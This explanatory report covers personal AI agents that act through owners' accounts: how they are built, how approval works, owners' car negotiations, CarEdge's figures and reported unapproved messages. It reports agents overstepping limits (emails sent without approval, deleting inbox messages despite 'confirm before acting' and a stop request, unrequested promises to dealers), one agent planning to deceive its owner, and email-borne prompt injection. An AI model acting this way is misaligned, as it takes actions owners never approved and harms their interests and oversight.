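# Personal AI assistants that act without approval: negotiations, complaints, businesses, and who is liable

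## How an assistant moves from giving advice to acting for its owner

A personal agent is an AI assistant that holds a person's accounts, credentials or payment details and can act through them. It can send email from the person's own address, pay with their card or press a shop for a refund. A chatbot drafts the email, but the person sends it. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gave the example of replying to a coworker's message. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent can read the message, work out what its user might want to say and send the reply on its own.

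An agent's owner is the person who sets it up and for whom it acts. Its provider can be the company or project behind the product or the developer of the language model inside it, which are often different organisations. The counterparty is the person or firm the agent deals with, such as a car dealer, an insurer or a bank.

When a chatbot drafts a message, the owner's click on "send" also serves as approval, so nobody has to design a separate approval step. An agent sends the message itself, which removes that click. Whether another form of approval replaces it depends on the product, the owner's settings and, to a surprising degree, how many prompts the owner will tolerate.

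### OpenClaw, Instinct and Muse

In November 2025 the developer Peter Steinberger released Clawdbot, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It was later renamed Moltbot, then OpenClaw. The program spread in January 2026, and at the end of that month Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that it had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, where developers share code and star projects they like. By 19 February it had more than 200,000, according to Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a machine-learning researcher's account of using it. Many people star software they never install, so these counts don't show how many people use the program.

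Willison's copy had tools to read and edit files, run commands, search the web and control a browser. These cover most of what a person does at a keyboard, so owners tried many different tasks. On its first website, the project advertised that Clawdbot would clear inboxes, send emails, manage calendars and check people in for flights. It also reprinted posts there from owners whose agents had submitted health reimbursements, found doctor's appointments and unsubscribed them from mailing lists. Because the project chose those posts, they show what people attempted but not how often it worked.

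By mid-February Steinberger had moved to OpenAI. The Hugging Face author called this an acquisition of OpenClaw, which conflates a founder changing employers with a company buying a project. OpenClaw was still publishing releases and documentation under its own name in mid-2026.

Instinct is a commercial service from Spear Street Technology, a start-up led by Noah Shinn, who had worked at the AI company Sierra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026). The funding round in that report, from late August, valued the firm at $2.5 billion. A month later the firm raised another $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation, and new users still needed an invitation code, according to Dotson's *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (2026). The agent has its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer,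 and owners text, call or email it as they would a human assistant. It can operate websites, read verification codes and charge the owner's bank card, according to an interview with Shinn, Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). The same piece put purchases through the service at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them travel. This figure comes from the company and is annualised, with the user base growing by 10% a day.

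In an outside test described in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) had Instinct do more ordinary tasks, such as watching flight prices, chasing airlines for missing points, contacting customer support, collecting insurance quotes and building a wedding invitation. He found it very useful, but it also sent an email he had not finished.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Owners use it through its own app or WhatsApp. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes an agent that can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel, check out with a one-time card number and negotiate, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. These are Meta's claims, and the post does not report how often Muse succeeds.

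### The working parts

All three products are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot access a mailbox on its own. A surrounding program, often called the harness, sends the model the owner's request and a list of tools, which are defined operations such as reading an email, transferring money or deleting a file. The model responds with either ordinary text or a request to use a tool, such as "search the inbox for messages from the landlord". The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer, which may take a few steps or hundreds.

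The harness carries out every action, so a check built into it can stop an action the owner hasn't approved. An instruction typed to the model can't do this, because it is only more text that influences what the model does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) likewise states that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

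The assistant then needs credentials to act for its owner. OpenClaw works from the owner's machine and any accounts the owner has connected. Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), owners may provide payment details and the usernames and passwords of third-party accounts, and linking Google Workspace gives access to Gmail, the calendar and stored documents. Meta stores passwords and card numbers separately so that Muse can use them without seeing them. This protects the password from leaking but doesn't limit what the agent does once it has logged in.

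Memory lets an agent carry on from one day to the next. OpenClaw keeps it in plain text files. The Hugging Face author counted seven that shape the agent's behaviour, including files on its identity, its tools and its user, plus a folder of daily notes. The agent rewrites these files itself. In the user file, the author found a "strategic decision filter" that the author had never dictated. The agent had put it together from watching the author work. An agent may therefore treat some of its own earlier guesses as its owner's wishes.

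The last part is a timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation describes a heartbeat as a scheduled turn that runs the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, even if nobody has written to it. The harness prompts the model to read a checklist file, follow it strictly and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. The sample checklist starts with a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. The harness skips the run if the file is empty, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Heartbeats continue through the night unless the owner sets active hours, and by default the harness does not deliver the resulting message to any chat channel. One owner on the Clawdbot site was pleasantly surprised that the agent checked in unprompted, and another used heartbeats to send automatic replies to chosen contacts.

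### One email, from arrival to reply

Suppose a plumber emails at noon, offers to come Thursday at nine for $180, and asks the owner to confirm by evening. The owner is in a meeting but has connected a mailbox and a calendar to the assistant.

1. The email arrives, and nothing happens until something wakes the agent: a notice from the mail service or the next heartbeat. The owner made the first approval decision long before, when connecting the mailbox. Muse's owners, for example, choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it.
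2. The harness fetches the message and adds it to the text in front of the model. A product could ask before opening each email, though few owners would bear it. The plumber's words now sit in the same stream as the owner's instructions, and a dishonest sender can exploit this with an email that reads like an order.
3. The model calls up the calendar, earlier messages from the plumber and the memory files. Each lookup touches private information, so each could require approval.
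4. The model settles on an answer: accept, haggle or wait for the owner. No tool runs here, so no gate in the harness can catch a mistake. The owner would see it only if the product showed its plan first.
5. The model writes a draft, which the owner could read and correct.
6. The harness sends the reply. This is the obvious place for a gate, and Muse has one here, since the owner cannot take back an email that the plumber has read.
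7. The agent puts the visit in the calendar, perhaps pays a deposit, and notes in its memory that the owner accepts $180 for a plumber. Consent to the email settles none of these. The memory note is the easiest to overlook, and it may shape the next negotiation.

An owner who approves the reply at step 6 sees its wording but not the dentist's appointment that the agent missed at step 3.

### Three ways of giving permission

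Under per-action approval, the agent must ask the owner before each step that has outside effects. Under standing permission, the owner consents once to a whole class of actions, such as sending email. Under open-ended delegation, the owner sets a goal and lets the agent choose the steps. An owner can combine these. For example, an owner may give the agent an open-ended goal, such as "Get me a cheaper phone contract," but still insist on approving every message to the phone company.

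An agent has some discretion whatever the setting. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that this is unavoidable because people delegate in short, under-specified sentences. The agent has to interpret the request, choose the actions and decide how to report on them, and it can depart from what the person intended at any of these stages.

The products divide the ground differently. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation sets out five modes for commands that the agent runs on a real machine:

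| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to run a command |
|---|---|
| deny | The harness blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs only if it is on the owner's list |
| ask | Listed commands run; for others the harness asks the owner |
| auto | Listed commands run; an automatic reviewer looks at the others before any question reaches the owner |
| full | It runs with no prompt |

An approval prompt can offer "allow always" as well as "allow once", and choosing "allow always" gives the assistant standing permission. If the entry for that permission names only a program, it allows every use of the program. An entry for a mail program would therefore cover any email to anyone, although owners can restrict an entry to particular arguments. An owner who wants to remove all prompts has to change two separate layers of settings, and OpenClaw calls the resulting setup "YOLO mode". If a command needs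 approval and the harness can't reach anyone, it refuses the command by default. These settings control commands and include no specific rule for emails or purchases.

In Muse, a second system called the Sentinel sits between the agent and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, the Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the owner. Owners can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse needs approval for sensitive acts such as sending email or buying something, but it can go ahead with lower-risk tasks the owner has already authorised.

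Huxiu reports that Instinct also has a gatekeeper for the agent's actions and a firewall against malicious input. Whatever safeguards were in place didn't stop the agent from sending Bhatia's unfinished reply to a company's press representative while he was still working out what to say. No harm came of it, and he has since told Instinct always to ask for permission. If that request is stored only in the conversation or the memory files, it is the kind of safeguard Yan warns about.

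### Why owners loosen approval

The most obvious reason owners let an assistant act without approval is the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the owner's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of the 290, the owner had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts gave the owner too little information. For instance, a request to run a routine-looking setup script doesn't show what the script will do. Because every report describes something that went wrong, these figures can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

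Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, found that users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which fits a move from checking every step to watching for trouble. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from an approval rate alone. A personal agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a coding agent's, since a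 programmer can often restore earlier code but an owner cannot take back a letter sent to an insurer.

Owners also let personal agents act without asking because much of their appeal is that they work while the owner is asleep or busy. An agent that needs approval overnight sits idle until the owner wakes. The Hugging Face author liked waking to a report of finished work. The author found OpenClaw awkward with OpenAI's Codex as its model because it kept asking about minor things, such as whether it could download something the author had just told it to use. The author preferred it with Anthropic's Claude, because it took more initiative. So the choice of model can change how often an agent asks, even if the owner doesn't change the settings.

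Standing rules seem to let users avoid approval prompts by deciding once, in advance. Yan tested this on 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

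The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than those who were asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. At four rules per person, the group had 35 people, each facing seven such actions, so about 60% of the overreach succeeded. The same calculation gives about 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. This was a scripted exercise, and the three designs differed in several ways at once, so it cannot isolate why the rules failed. Still, a 40% failure rate under the strictest mode casts doubt on the idea that human approval makes an action safe. Meta's executives told Axios that they also worried about people approving by reflex.

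### Three kinds of unapproved act

When an agent does something its owner never approved, the owner may have said quite different things beforehand.

An agent may act within a broad delegation. An owner who tells an agent to get a good price on a car, and leaves the emails to it, has asked for such emails without approving their wording. An agent may also act on an instruction it has misread. One owner on the Clawdbot site wrote that his agent had started a fight with his insurer "because of a wrong interpretation of my response". Or the agent may act against an explicit instruction. Yan opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox, even after she told it to stop.

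A misreading can be hard to tell from a breach of instructions. Bhatia had not forbidden Instinct to send his draft, and the agent may have misread a remark about the wording as approval. He has since told it always to ask, so doing the same again would breach an explicit instruction. Outsiders usually learn about the instruction from the owner, after the event, and owners rarely publish the full exchange. The distinction matters beyond blame, because the authority an owner gave the agent affects whether a bargain binds the owner.

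*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. It adds that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. An owner who refuses one command may therefore think they have refused the whole idea, even though the agent can still try to carry it out another way.

An agent can complete a task successfully and still act without its owner's approval. Pochampally and colleagues, cited by Mittal and colleagues, found that users often regret an agent's overstepping even when they rate the finished task a success. Mittal and colleagues studied 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, mostly from communities of programmers and model enthusiasts. Their classifier identified 4,367 posts, under 3%, that described an agent departing from what its user expected. This share is not a failure rate, because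 people post what they think is worth posting and the classifier missed about a third of the relevant cases when checked against human readers. In a follow-up with 73 experienced users, the failures that people rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Owners can report only the failures they notice, so their accounts probably leave out some of the worst cases.

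## Owners' reports of agents that negotiated for them

Haggling over a car suits a personal agent because much of it can happen by email, the buyer can set a target price in advance, and the sale isn't final until someone signs. Many people also dislike haggling enough to hand over all of it. A few owners of agents have published accounts of doing so. An American company, CarEdge, sells car negotiation as a service and publishes running totals of what it says its customers saved.

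### AJ Stuyvenberg's car

In January 2026, software engineer AJ Stuyvenberg asked OpenClaw to get him a car at a good price. He wrote about the purchase, and *You Could Use AI to Negotiate Your Next Car Purchase*, an essay by an AI strategy consultant, retells it.

Stuyvenberg told the agent to look up a fair price on Reddit, get quotes from eight to ten local dealerships, and use the competing quotes to bargain for the best price. The agent started by filling out contact forms on the dealers' websites. When dealers replied by email, it sent them their competitors' quotes. Some dealers tried to phone or text, and Stuyvenberg and the agent politely steered them back to email, because agents like this one handled calls badly. They had a deal after three days. According to the essay, Stuyvenberg saved over $4,200 and didn't visit a showroom until he was ready to sign.

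Buyers used this tactic long before the software existed. Suppose one dealer quotes $40,000 and another $39,400. The buyer sends the lower quote to the first dealer and asks for a better price. If that dealer offers $39,000, the buyer sends the new quote to the second dealer, and continues until neither will go lower. Only the buyer sees all the correspondence. Anyone with email can do this by hand, but with ten dealers it takes dozens of messages over several days. The agent probably helped mainly by writing those messages.

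Stuyvenberg gave the agent an open-ended request to negotiate, and nothing in the story suggests that it disobeyed him. He completed the purchase himself and could have declined to sign. But signing at the end protects an owner less than approving each action does, because an owner who looks only at the final price may never read what the agent told the losing dealers in his name.

The story became simpler as it spread. Willison, who hadn't dared install the program himself, linked to it on 30 January as an example of the value people were getting by "throwing caution to the wind". By March, OpenClaw Hunt's *AI Car Negotiation Agent* (2026), an entry on a website that collects uses for the program, reported that the developer gave OpenClaw "one job: buy him a car" and never sent an email himself. The claim about emails may be literally true, but the entry leaves out the calls and texts he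 redirected. It also wrongly describes the $4,200 as coming off the "final price", which already includes the discount.

The essay doesn't reproduce the dealers' emails or the bill of sale, which would settle most of the details, including the price, the date and who agreed to what. It also says CarEdge launched in mid-2024, about a year before the date the company's chief executive gave, so its smaller details deserve some caution. Stuyvenberg was also better placed than most car buyers to set up the agent and notice if it went wrong. His profile on DEV Community, a publishing site for programmers, lists him as a staff engineer at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems.

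He also took a security risk. Willison warned that owners were connecting the program to their private email and data, which created what he calls the "lethal trifecta", a system that can read private information, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. An agent that negotiates from its owner's mailbox has all three. The essay mentions that researchers had used emails to trick the program into forwarding an owner's private mail to an attacker. In a negotiation, the most useful secret is often the highest price the owner will pay, which the agent may have on file.

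### A Volkswagen and a phone company

Another developer gave Anthropic's Claude a similar job when he wanted to buy a 2026 Volkswagen Golf R. He used Claude's desktop app with an extension that let it control his browser, and he created a separate email address for the purchase. In his prompt, he asked for at least $3,000 off the manufacturer's recommended price and said he preferred to deal only by email.

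Claude searched the websites of more than 20 California dealerships for the names of general managers and sales managers and wrote to each of them personally, whereas Stuyvenberg's agent had used the contact forms. The developer says he got a price more than $2,000 below the sticker, though the discount was apparently smaller than he had asked for. Two purchases of different cars from different dealers aren't enough to tell which approach works better.

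Claude also put pressure on the dealers that the owner hadn't asked for, telling them that the "first dealer to hit my number gets the business". A friend negotiating for him might well have written the same thing, and it falls within a broad instruction to negotiate. But Claude was also making a promise in the owner's name about how he would choose. If two dealers had reached the number an hour apart and the second had the better car, he would have had to break that promise or take the worse deal. Whether an agent's emailed acceptance can legally bind the buyer is a separate question.

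In February 2026, WIRED reporter Will Knight published an account of a worse experience. He had let OpenClaw handle several chores, including bargaining with his phone company. When he replaced its model with one whose safety training had been removed, the agent went from trying to get him a better deal to planning how to deceive him, and he stopped it.

Knight deliberately removed a safeguard, so his story is little evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary set-up acts against its owner. It does show that tools and permissions alone don't determine whose interests an agent serves, because the harness and the task stayed much the same and the model made the difference. Knight also had a reason to publish whatever happened, since a failure makes at least as good an article as a success, whereas owners usually post about buying a car only after getting a good price.

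### What CarEdge's totals show

CarEdge's figures include failed negotiations, which personal stories rarely do. Zach Shefska and his father Ray founded the company in 2020, and it launched its AI negotiator on 17 July 2025. Smith (2025) reported the company's claims eight weeks later in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*. The agent was an existing language model with CarEdge's pricing data and negotiation training added. After a customer paid $40 for a month's access and chose a vehicle, the agent created an email address and phone number and bargained with dealers. Shefska said the average customer saved over $1,000 and about five hours.

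CarEdge calls these contact details an "alias" that protects the customer's privacy. They also let the agent work without access to the customer's own mailbox. The agent can still say something foolish to a dealer, but it has no old correspondence to leak or delete. Without that access, it is a borderline case of a personal agent. The Golf R buyer got some of the same protection from his separate email address, and the essay about Stuyvenberg recommends a separate address, phone number and computer for anyone copying him.

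CarEdge (2026) keeps a public page of results and updates it daily. It counts every session of outreach to a dealer as a negotiation, whether or not the dealer answers. It gives an average saving per "win", a case where the price came down, but doesn't state what share of sessions ended in one. Through 25 September 2026, the page reported $66.1 million in total savings and $2,661 per win. If all the savings came from wins, there were about 24,840 wins, or about 16% of the 158,198 sessions.

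The page's breakdown of savings by size gives the same answer. It covers only negotiations with more than one quote for the same car, and the groups with a saving above zero add up to the number of wins.

| Figures through | Sessions | Total saved | Average per win | Sessions with several quotes | Wins | Wins as share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2026 | 158,198 | $66.1m | $2,661 | 31,347 | 24,850 | 15.7% |
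| 22 October 2026 | 157,314 | $74.1m | $2,640 | 35,178 | 28,074 | 17.8% |

Most of the other sessions ended before any bargaining. In the figures through 25 September, 30% drew no reply from a dealer. About half drew a reply but not the several quotes for one car that CarEdge needs to calculate a saving. Only about 4% had several quotes and no reduction. When the agent did get several quotes from a dealer for the same car, the price fell about 79% of the time. CarEdge calls this 79% its "win rate", which readers could easily mistake for a share of all negotiations. California, for example, shows 6,676 negotiations and a 79% win rate, which looks like more than 5,200 wins, but dividing the state's total savings by its average saving gives about 2,755.

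The 16% success rate is per session, so it also doesn't mean that the agent fails 84% of customers. In September 2025, Smith reported over 10,000 deployments and over 2,000 paying customers, or roughly five deployments per customer. A customer who approaches five dealers needs only one good offer, so at that ratio most customers could have received a lower quote from at least one dealer.

But the same fact weakens the $66.1 million total. If a customer gets two dealers to drop their prices by $2,000 each, CarEdge's method can count $4,000, although the customer will probably buy one car and save at most $2,000. Because the method works from quotes, a customer who never buys a car can still add to the total.

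Some of CarEdge's cumulative totals, which shouldn't fall, were lower in a later version of the page. CarEdge reported 157,314 sessions through 22 October, 884 fewer than on 25 September, while savings had risen by $8 million. At the page's own rate of about 2,200 new sessions a week, the session count should have risen by around 8,500. The totals for messages sent and hours saved also fell.

CarEdge must have removed old sessions or changed how it counts them, but it doesn't say which on the page. The reason may be harmless, such as clearing out duplicates. But the share of wins rose from about 16% to about 18% partly because CarEdge was counting fewer sessions, so the rise doesn't show that the agent got better at bargaining.

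### The missing comparison price

A saving is the difference between two prices, and these reports usually give more attention to the second one. The purchases described by their owners or by CarEdge use several starting points:

| Purchase | Reported saving | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Stuyvenberg's car | over $4,200 | no starting price in the essay's retelling |
| Volkswagen Golf R | over $2,000 | sticker price |
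| Toyota RAV4, through CarEdge | $1,756 | the dealer's initial quote of $37,356 |
| Honda Accord, through CarEdge | $1,280 | the original price including taxes and fees |
| Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid, through CarEdge | $4,000 | sticker price |
| Chevrolet Corvette, through CarEdge | $5,000 | sticker price |

The two largest CarEdge examples are also the weakest. Both cars were 2023 models, but the AI negotiator launched in July 2025. Either the cars were about two years old when the customers bought them, so a discount from the original sticker price is unremarkable, or the testimonials describe help CarEdge gave before the negotiator existed.

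Owners want to know how much less they paid than they would have paid without the agent. Suppose an agent negotiates the price of a car down from a $50,000 sticker price to $45,800. The owner can truthfully report saving $4,200, but if they would have bargained the dealer down to $47,000 alone, the agent saved them $1,200. If other buyers in the area were paying an average of $45,500 that month, the owner paid $300 more than average, and the report of a $4,200 saving would still be true.

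CarEdge calculates its running total by subtracting the final quote for each car from the highest quote. This is stricter than starting from the sticker price, but it can still overstate savings. If a dealer raises the price and leaves it there, CarEdge records a saving of zero instead of a loss. If the dealer quotes $40,000, adds a $1,000 protection plan and then removes it, CarEdge can record a saving of $1,000 even though the customer is back at the first price.

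This measure would record many wins even if a dealer's quotes went up and down at random. The last of two quotes would be below the highest half the time, and the last of four would be below it three times out of four. Real dealers do lower their prices under pressure, so much of CarEdge's 79% is probably genuine bargaining, but the measure can't separate that from random movement.

This also affects what CarEdge calls the "persistence premium". Negotiations with two rounds saved $1,305 on average, those with three saved $2,045, and those with four or more saved $3,152. CarEdge concludes that every additional round increases the savings. This may be partly true, because a buyer who accepts the first counteroffer gives up any later one. But the highest quote is also likely to be higher when there are more quotes. And negotiations probably last longer when the car is expensive or the first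 quote is heavily padded, since there is more to bargain over. A fourth round wouldn't save another $1,000 if the dealer had already reached its lowest price.

Dealers' add-ons cause a similar problem. CarEdge says its agent removes add-ons such as paint protection and window tint, worth an average of $281 per negotiation. Some dealers include these in the first quote expecting buyers to object. Removing them is useful, but a human buyer who read the quote carefully might have done the same.

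A fair test would assign some buyers to an agent and leave others to bargain for themselves, then compare what they paid for similar cars. Experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal and simulated bargaining come closer to this, though without real car dealers. CarEdge could use its existing records for a simpler test, comparing its customers' final purchase prices with what other people paid for the same model in the same state and month. Smith reported that the company had fed its system six years of prices from hundreds of thousands of car transactions. Stuyvenberg's agent started by searching Reddit for what other people had paid, and comparing the final price with that would have been more informative than the $4,200 figure.

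Time savings are easier to believe, because someone would otherwise have had to write the emails. CarEdge reports 728,955 hours saved through 25 September, an average of about 4.6 hours per session, counting the 30% of sessions in which no dealer replied. Where it has no usage data, it estimates the hours from the number of rounds. But a customer who would otherwise have visited one showroom and bought a car that afternoon hasn't saved the hours it takes to write to five dealers.

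Nobody knows how many other owners tried this, and a better starting price wouldn't fill that gap in the individual stories. An owner whose agent wrote to ten dealers and failed to get a deal has little to post about. Others may have got a poor price without realising it, because they never saw the offer a better negotiator would have won. For example, an agent could reveal its owner's limit in the first email, get a price just under it, and leave the owner delighted. Two successful car purchases show that an agent can do the job, but not how often agents succeed.

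### Whether the dealers knew

The essay about Stuyvenberg states confidently that dealers took his agent for a normal buyer who cared about price, but it doesn't quote any of them. The claim is still plausible, because the agent used the ordinary contact forms and Stuyvenberg himself helped handle calls and texts. The Golf R dealers received personal emails about "my number", which would naturally seem to come from a person.

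According to the same essay, the main advantage of running one's own agent is that dealers treat it like an ordinary consumer, whereas they recognise CarEdge's customers at once and adjust their tactics. Smith doesn't report whether CarEdge's agent tells dealers what it is. An alias hides the buyer's name and number, but a sales manager who gets enough similar messages may well work out where they come from.

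It isn't clear whether a dealer that recognized an agent would offer a higher or lower price. The dealer might quote its lowest price at the start to save time, knowing that the agent won't get tired or give in to an invented deadline. It might also answer the message last, assuming that several other dealers had received the same one.

Human brokers offer a rough comparison with AI agents. Motor1's *Man Goes To Car Dealership. Then His Car Salesman Does Deal* describes a salesman who sold a car through Delivrd, a service that negotiates for buyers, to the disdain of other salespeople. One case can't show what dealers in general would do, but a salesman who wants to sell a car may not mind who is bargaining, even if his colleagues do.

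The fall in CarEdge's reported response rate is at least partly due to the company's unexplained recount, so it isn't good evidence that dealers were growing tired of the agent. The share of sessions with any dealer reply was 70% on 25 September and 64% on 22 October. Applied to the session counts, these rates mean that the number of sessions that had ever received a reply fell by about 10,000, which can't happen in a consistent cumulative count.

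Answering agents also takes up dealers' time. Through 25 September, dealers had sent CarEdge's agent about 1.54 million messages, or roughly 62 for every win, though some were probably automatic. Shefska told Smith that the company charges a fee partly so that people who are only trying out the technology don't flood dealers with enquiries. A free agent on the owner's own computer lacks this deterrent. The effort of writing to 20 managers by name suggests that a buyer is serious, but software removes most of that effort, so dealers who can't tell whether a person or software wrote to them may waste time on people who were never going to buy.

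Dealers also use this kind of software. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. The Autopian, writing about a dealership that did honour its chatbot's deal, argued that a business can't replace employees with AI to save money and then refuse to accept what the AI says on its behalf. A dealer could make much the same argument to a car buyer whose agent had promised too much.

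## Owners' reports of complaints and messages they had not asked for

Unlike the car buyers, who had asked their agents to write to strangers, some owners learned of a message only after their agent had sent it. One of the earliest such cases concerns an insurance claim and is known only from three sentences on social media.

### The email to Lemonade

A user called Hormold posted that his agent had "accidentally started a fight with Lemonade Insurance" by misinterpreting his response. He wrote that after the agent's email, the insurer started to reinvestigate the case "instead of instantly rejecting it", and he thanked the AI. Clawdbot's site included the post among its endorsements.

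The post doesn't include the email or mention what the claim was for, how much money was at stake or whether Lemonade eventually paid. It's also unclear whether "my response" means Hormold's answer to the insurer, which the agent was supposed to pass on, or his answer to the agent when it asked what to do. If he meant his answer to the insurer, he had approved a message and the agent got the content wrong; otherwise, he may not have approved any message.

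Lemonade's version of events is also missing. Vanian (2021) reported in *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I* that in May 2021 the company deleted a tweet about using AI to detect "non-verbal cues" of fraud in customers' videos. Lemonade then stated, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." If that was still true when Hormold's agent wrote, either a person made the instant rejection or Hormold was describing what he expected to happen. His wording doesn't make clear whether Lemonade had already rejected his claim.

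The post also does not show that the agent argued well. A short note from Hormold himself might have had the same effect, since insurers often take a second look when a customer objects in writing, though they may refuse again.

The story changed slightly when other people retold it. Li wrote in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, that an OpenClaw agent "escalated a dispute" with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation. "Escalated" implies that there was already a dispute, and "reopened" implies that Lemonade had closed the case. Li's wording also leaves out the misreading that Hormold blamed for the incident. Li cites a blog post by the payments company Privacy.com, so this account is third-hand. Calling the email a "legal rebuttal" or a "filing" would stray further from Hormold's account, which mentioned an email and a fight but no legal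 argument or document lodged with a court or regulator.

Li uses the case to argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk of agents, because the records of what an agent did are sparse and its behaviour is hard to predict. That may well be true in general, but the record of this case could be sparse simply because Hormold, who probably still has the email in his sent folder, published so little of it.

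### The complaint to a bank

Even less is known about a complaint that an agent reportedly made to a bank in the autumn of 2026. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, wrote that an agent "called a bank without authorization to file a complaint". Vogel runs EqualAI, which promotes AI governance, and mentions the call in passing in an opinion piece. She doesn't name the bank, the customer, the agent or her source.

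Nine days earlier, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* on agents inside customers' accounts at large US banks, relying mostly on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to those people, some banks had tracked agents that "contact call centers or appear to take actions independent of user instructions". The "or" makes it unclear whether the agents that contacted call centres were acting on instructions. Mills's article doesn't mention a complaint, so Vogel may have got that detail from other coverage.

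A bank and its customer can mean different things by "authorization". Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so they can call an agent unauthorized even if the customer gave it the password and told it exactly what to do. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that many of the cases would be of this kind. An agent that complained "without authorization" may have surprised its owner, or it may have done what its owner wanted and broken only the bank's rules.

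One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish an agent a customer had authorised from one that had "gone rogue" and got into the account. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, although Mills's sources said it had begun blocking third-party agents.

An unrequested call is at least technically plausible. Instinct has its own phone number, and Grok Bot calls businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Suppose an owner tells such an agent to "sort out" a $35 overdraft fee. The agent rings the bank and, when the first employee refuses a refund, asks to make a formal complaint. The owner never mentioned a complaint, but it is an obvious next step towards the goal. The bank would probably have a recording of what the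 agent asked for, but not the owner's messages, which would show how much of it the owner wanted.

### The email to the FBI

On 20 September 2026, Katie Miller shared screenshots on X of a Reddit discussion in which a user said ChatGPT had emailed the FBI without being prompted. Her post drew more than 8.2 million views, according to International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The same day, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) presented the story as the user's claim. Two days later, International Business Times UK found no independent evidence that the email had been sent.

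The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT describing what it did with the user's connected Gmail account. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model writes replies that fit the conversation and may apologize for sending an email when a user accuses it of doing so, even if it sent nothing. Screenshots are also easy to crop or fake, and genuine ones can leave out an earlier instruction. The message in the Gmail sent folder would be much better evidence, as would OpenAI's record of which tools the model used.

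The promise of "no more" unauthorised actions also offers little protection, because ChatGPT keeps the same access to Gmail until the user disconnects the account or restricts what ChatGPT can do with it.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company's review covered its own agents' internet access during training and evaluation. No owner had connected those agents to a mailbox, so the disclosure does not confirm the FBI story.

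### Stanton's email and other unwanted messages

There is better evidence for a much less dramatic email. In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, posted under her own name that Instinct had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (The AI Downside, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes her post. Stanton disconnected her email from the service and wrote that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero".

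It isn't clear what Stanton had told Instinct about sending messages, so it may have disobeyed her or acted on a permission she had given without thinking. Still, her account fits Bhatia's report of his unfinished draft. Both testers gave their names and described a minor embarrassment rather than a loss they might have been tempted to exaggerate. Their accounts make it likely that Instinct sometimes sent email without its owner's approval in the summer of 2026, but they don't show how often.

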